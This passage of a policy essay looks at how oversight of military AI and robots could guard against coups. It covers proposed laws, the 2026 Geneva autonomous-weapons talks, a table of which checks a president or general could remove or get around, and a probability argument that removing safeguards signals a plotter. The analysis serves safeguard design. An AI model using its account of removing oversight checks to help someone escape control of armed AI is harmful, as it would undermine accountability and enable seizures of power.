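Congress could strengthen these checks by law, but it has passed little so far. Besides the Senate committee's draft defense bill, senators have proposed making the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) backs Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal for more oversight of military AI. Getto wants any law to require auditable records of every military use of AI and to let people with clearance inspect classified models. Nearly everyone in this debate is thinking about accidents, civilian deaths and nuclear war, but records and inspections would also make it harder to prepare a coup unnoticed.

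Governments met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a UN conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had urged them to spend one year negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, based on elements drawn up by a group of government experts. More than 100 states supported a treaty. Russia obstructed it and the United States didn't back binding rules, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing *The Guardian* and the Associated Press. The convention works by consensus, so the talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028, but no commitment to make it binding.

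Even a treaty would have done little against a coup. The convention applies to wars, including civil wars, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances, and a general who took a capital without a fight might never start an armed conflict in the legal sense. A treaty that stopped armies from owning certain weapons would help more, because a plotter can't use robots that his country doesn't have.

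### Whether a plotter could remove the checks

A leader determined to seize power could first dismiss the inspectors, change suppliers and pack the courts. These safeguards would then restrain only people who weren't dangerous. This is a serious objection to relying on them against a president, but it is weaker for a general, who has far fewer ways to remove them.

| Check | Who could remove or get around it | Could a general do it alone? |
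|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The defense secretary, by changing supplier | Only if he controls purchasing |
| Several suppliers | The officials who buy the software | Only if he controls purchasing |
| Audits | Whoever the auditors report to | Only if they report to him |
| Limits on deployment at home | The president, by declaring an insurrection, or Congress | No, but he could disobey them |
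| Courts | The president and Congress, slowly | No, but he could act before they ruled |
| Protected whistleblowers | The president, by dismissing inspectors, or Congress | No, but he could frighten his staff |

An officer who both bought and commanded the robots could change suppliers and contract terms on his own. That is another reason to separate the two jobs in the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

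Forethought argues that even a head of state can't remove some safeguards alone. Changing a statute takes a majority in the legislature, and a company can refuse to retrain its model. Removing safeguards also takes public steps that might warn others, though such warnings are easy to misread. Suppose that one leader in 100 is planning a coup, that every plotter removes a given safeguard, and that one in five innocent leaders also removes it because it is slow or annoying. A leader who removes it then has about a 5% chance of being a plotter. If he removes three such safeguards, the chance rises to 56%, provided that innocent leaders decide about each one separately. But innocent leaders who dislike one safeguard will probably dislike the others, so the true figure would be lower.

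Forethought also argues that many plotters don't set out to seize power but do so when the chance comes. Chun Doo-hwan is a plausible example, since he took advantage of Park's assassination by somebody else. Legal rules didn't stop him, but he had only seven weeks to prepare. If his soldiers had been robots that needed a signature from outside the army, and changing this had required a new law or months of retraining, he would probably have run out of time.
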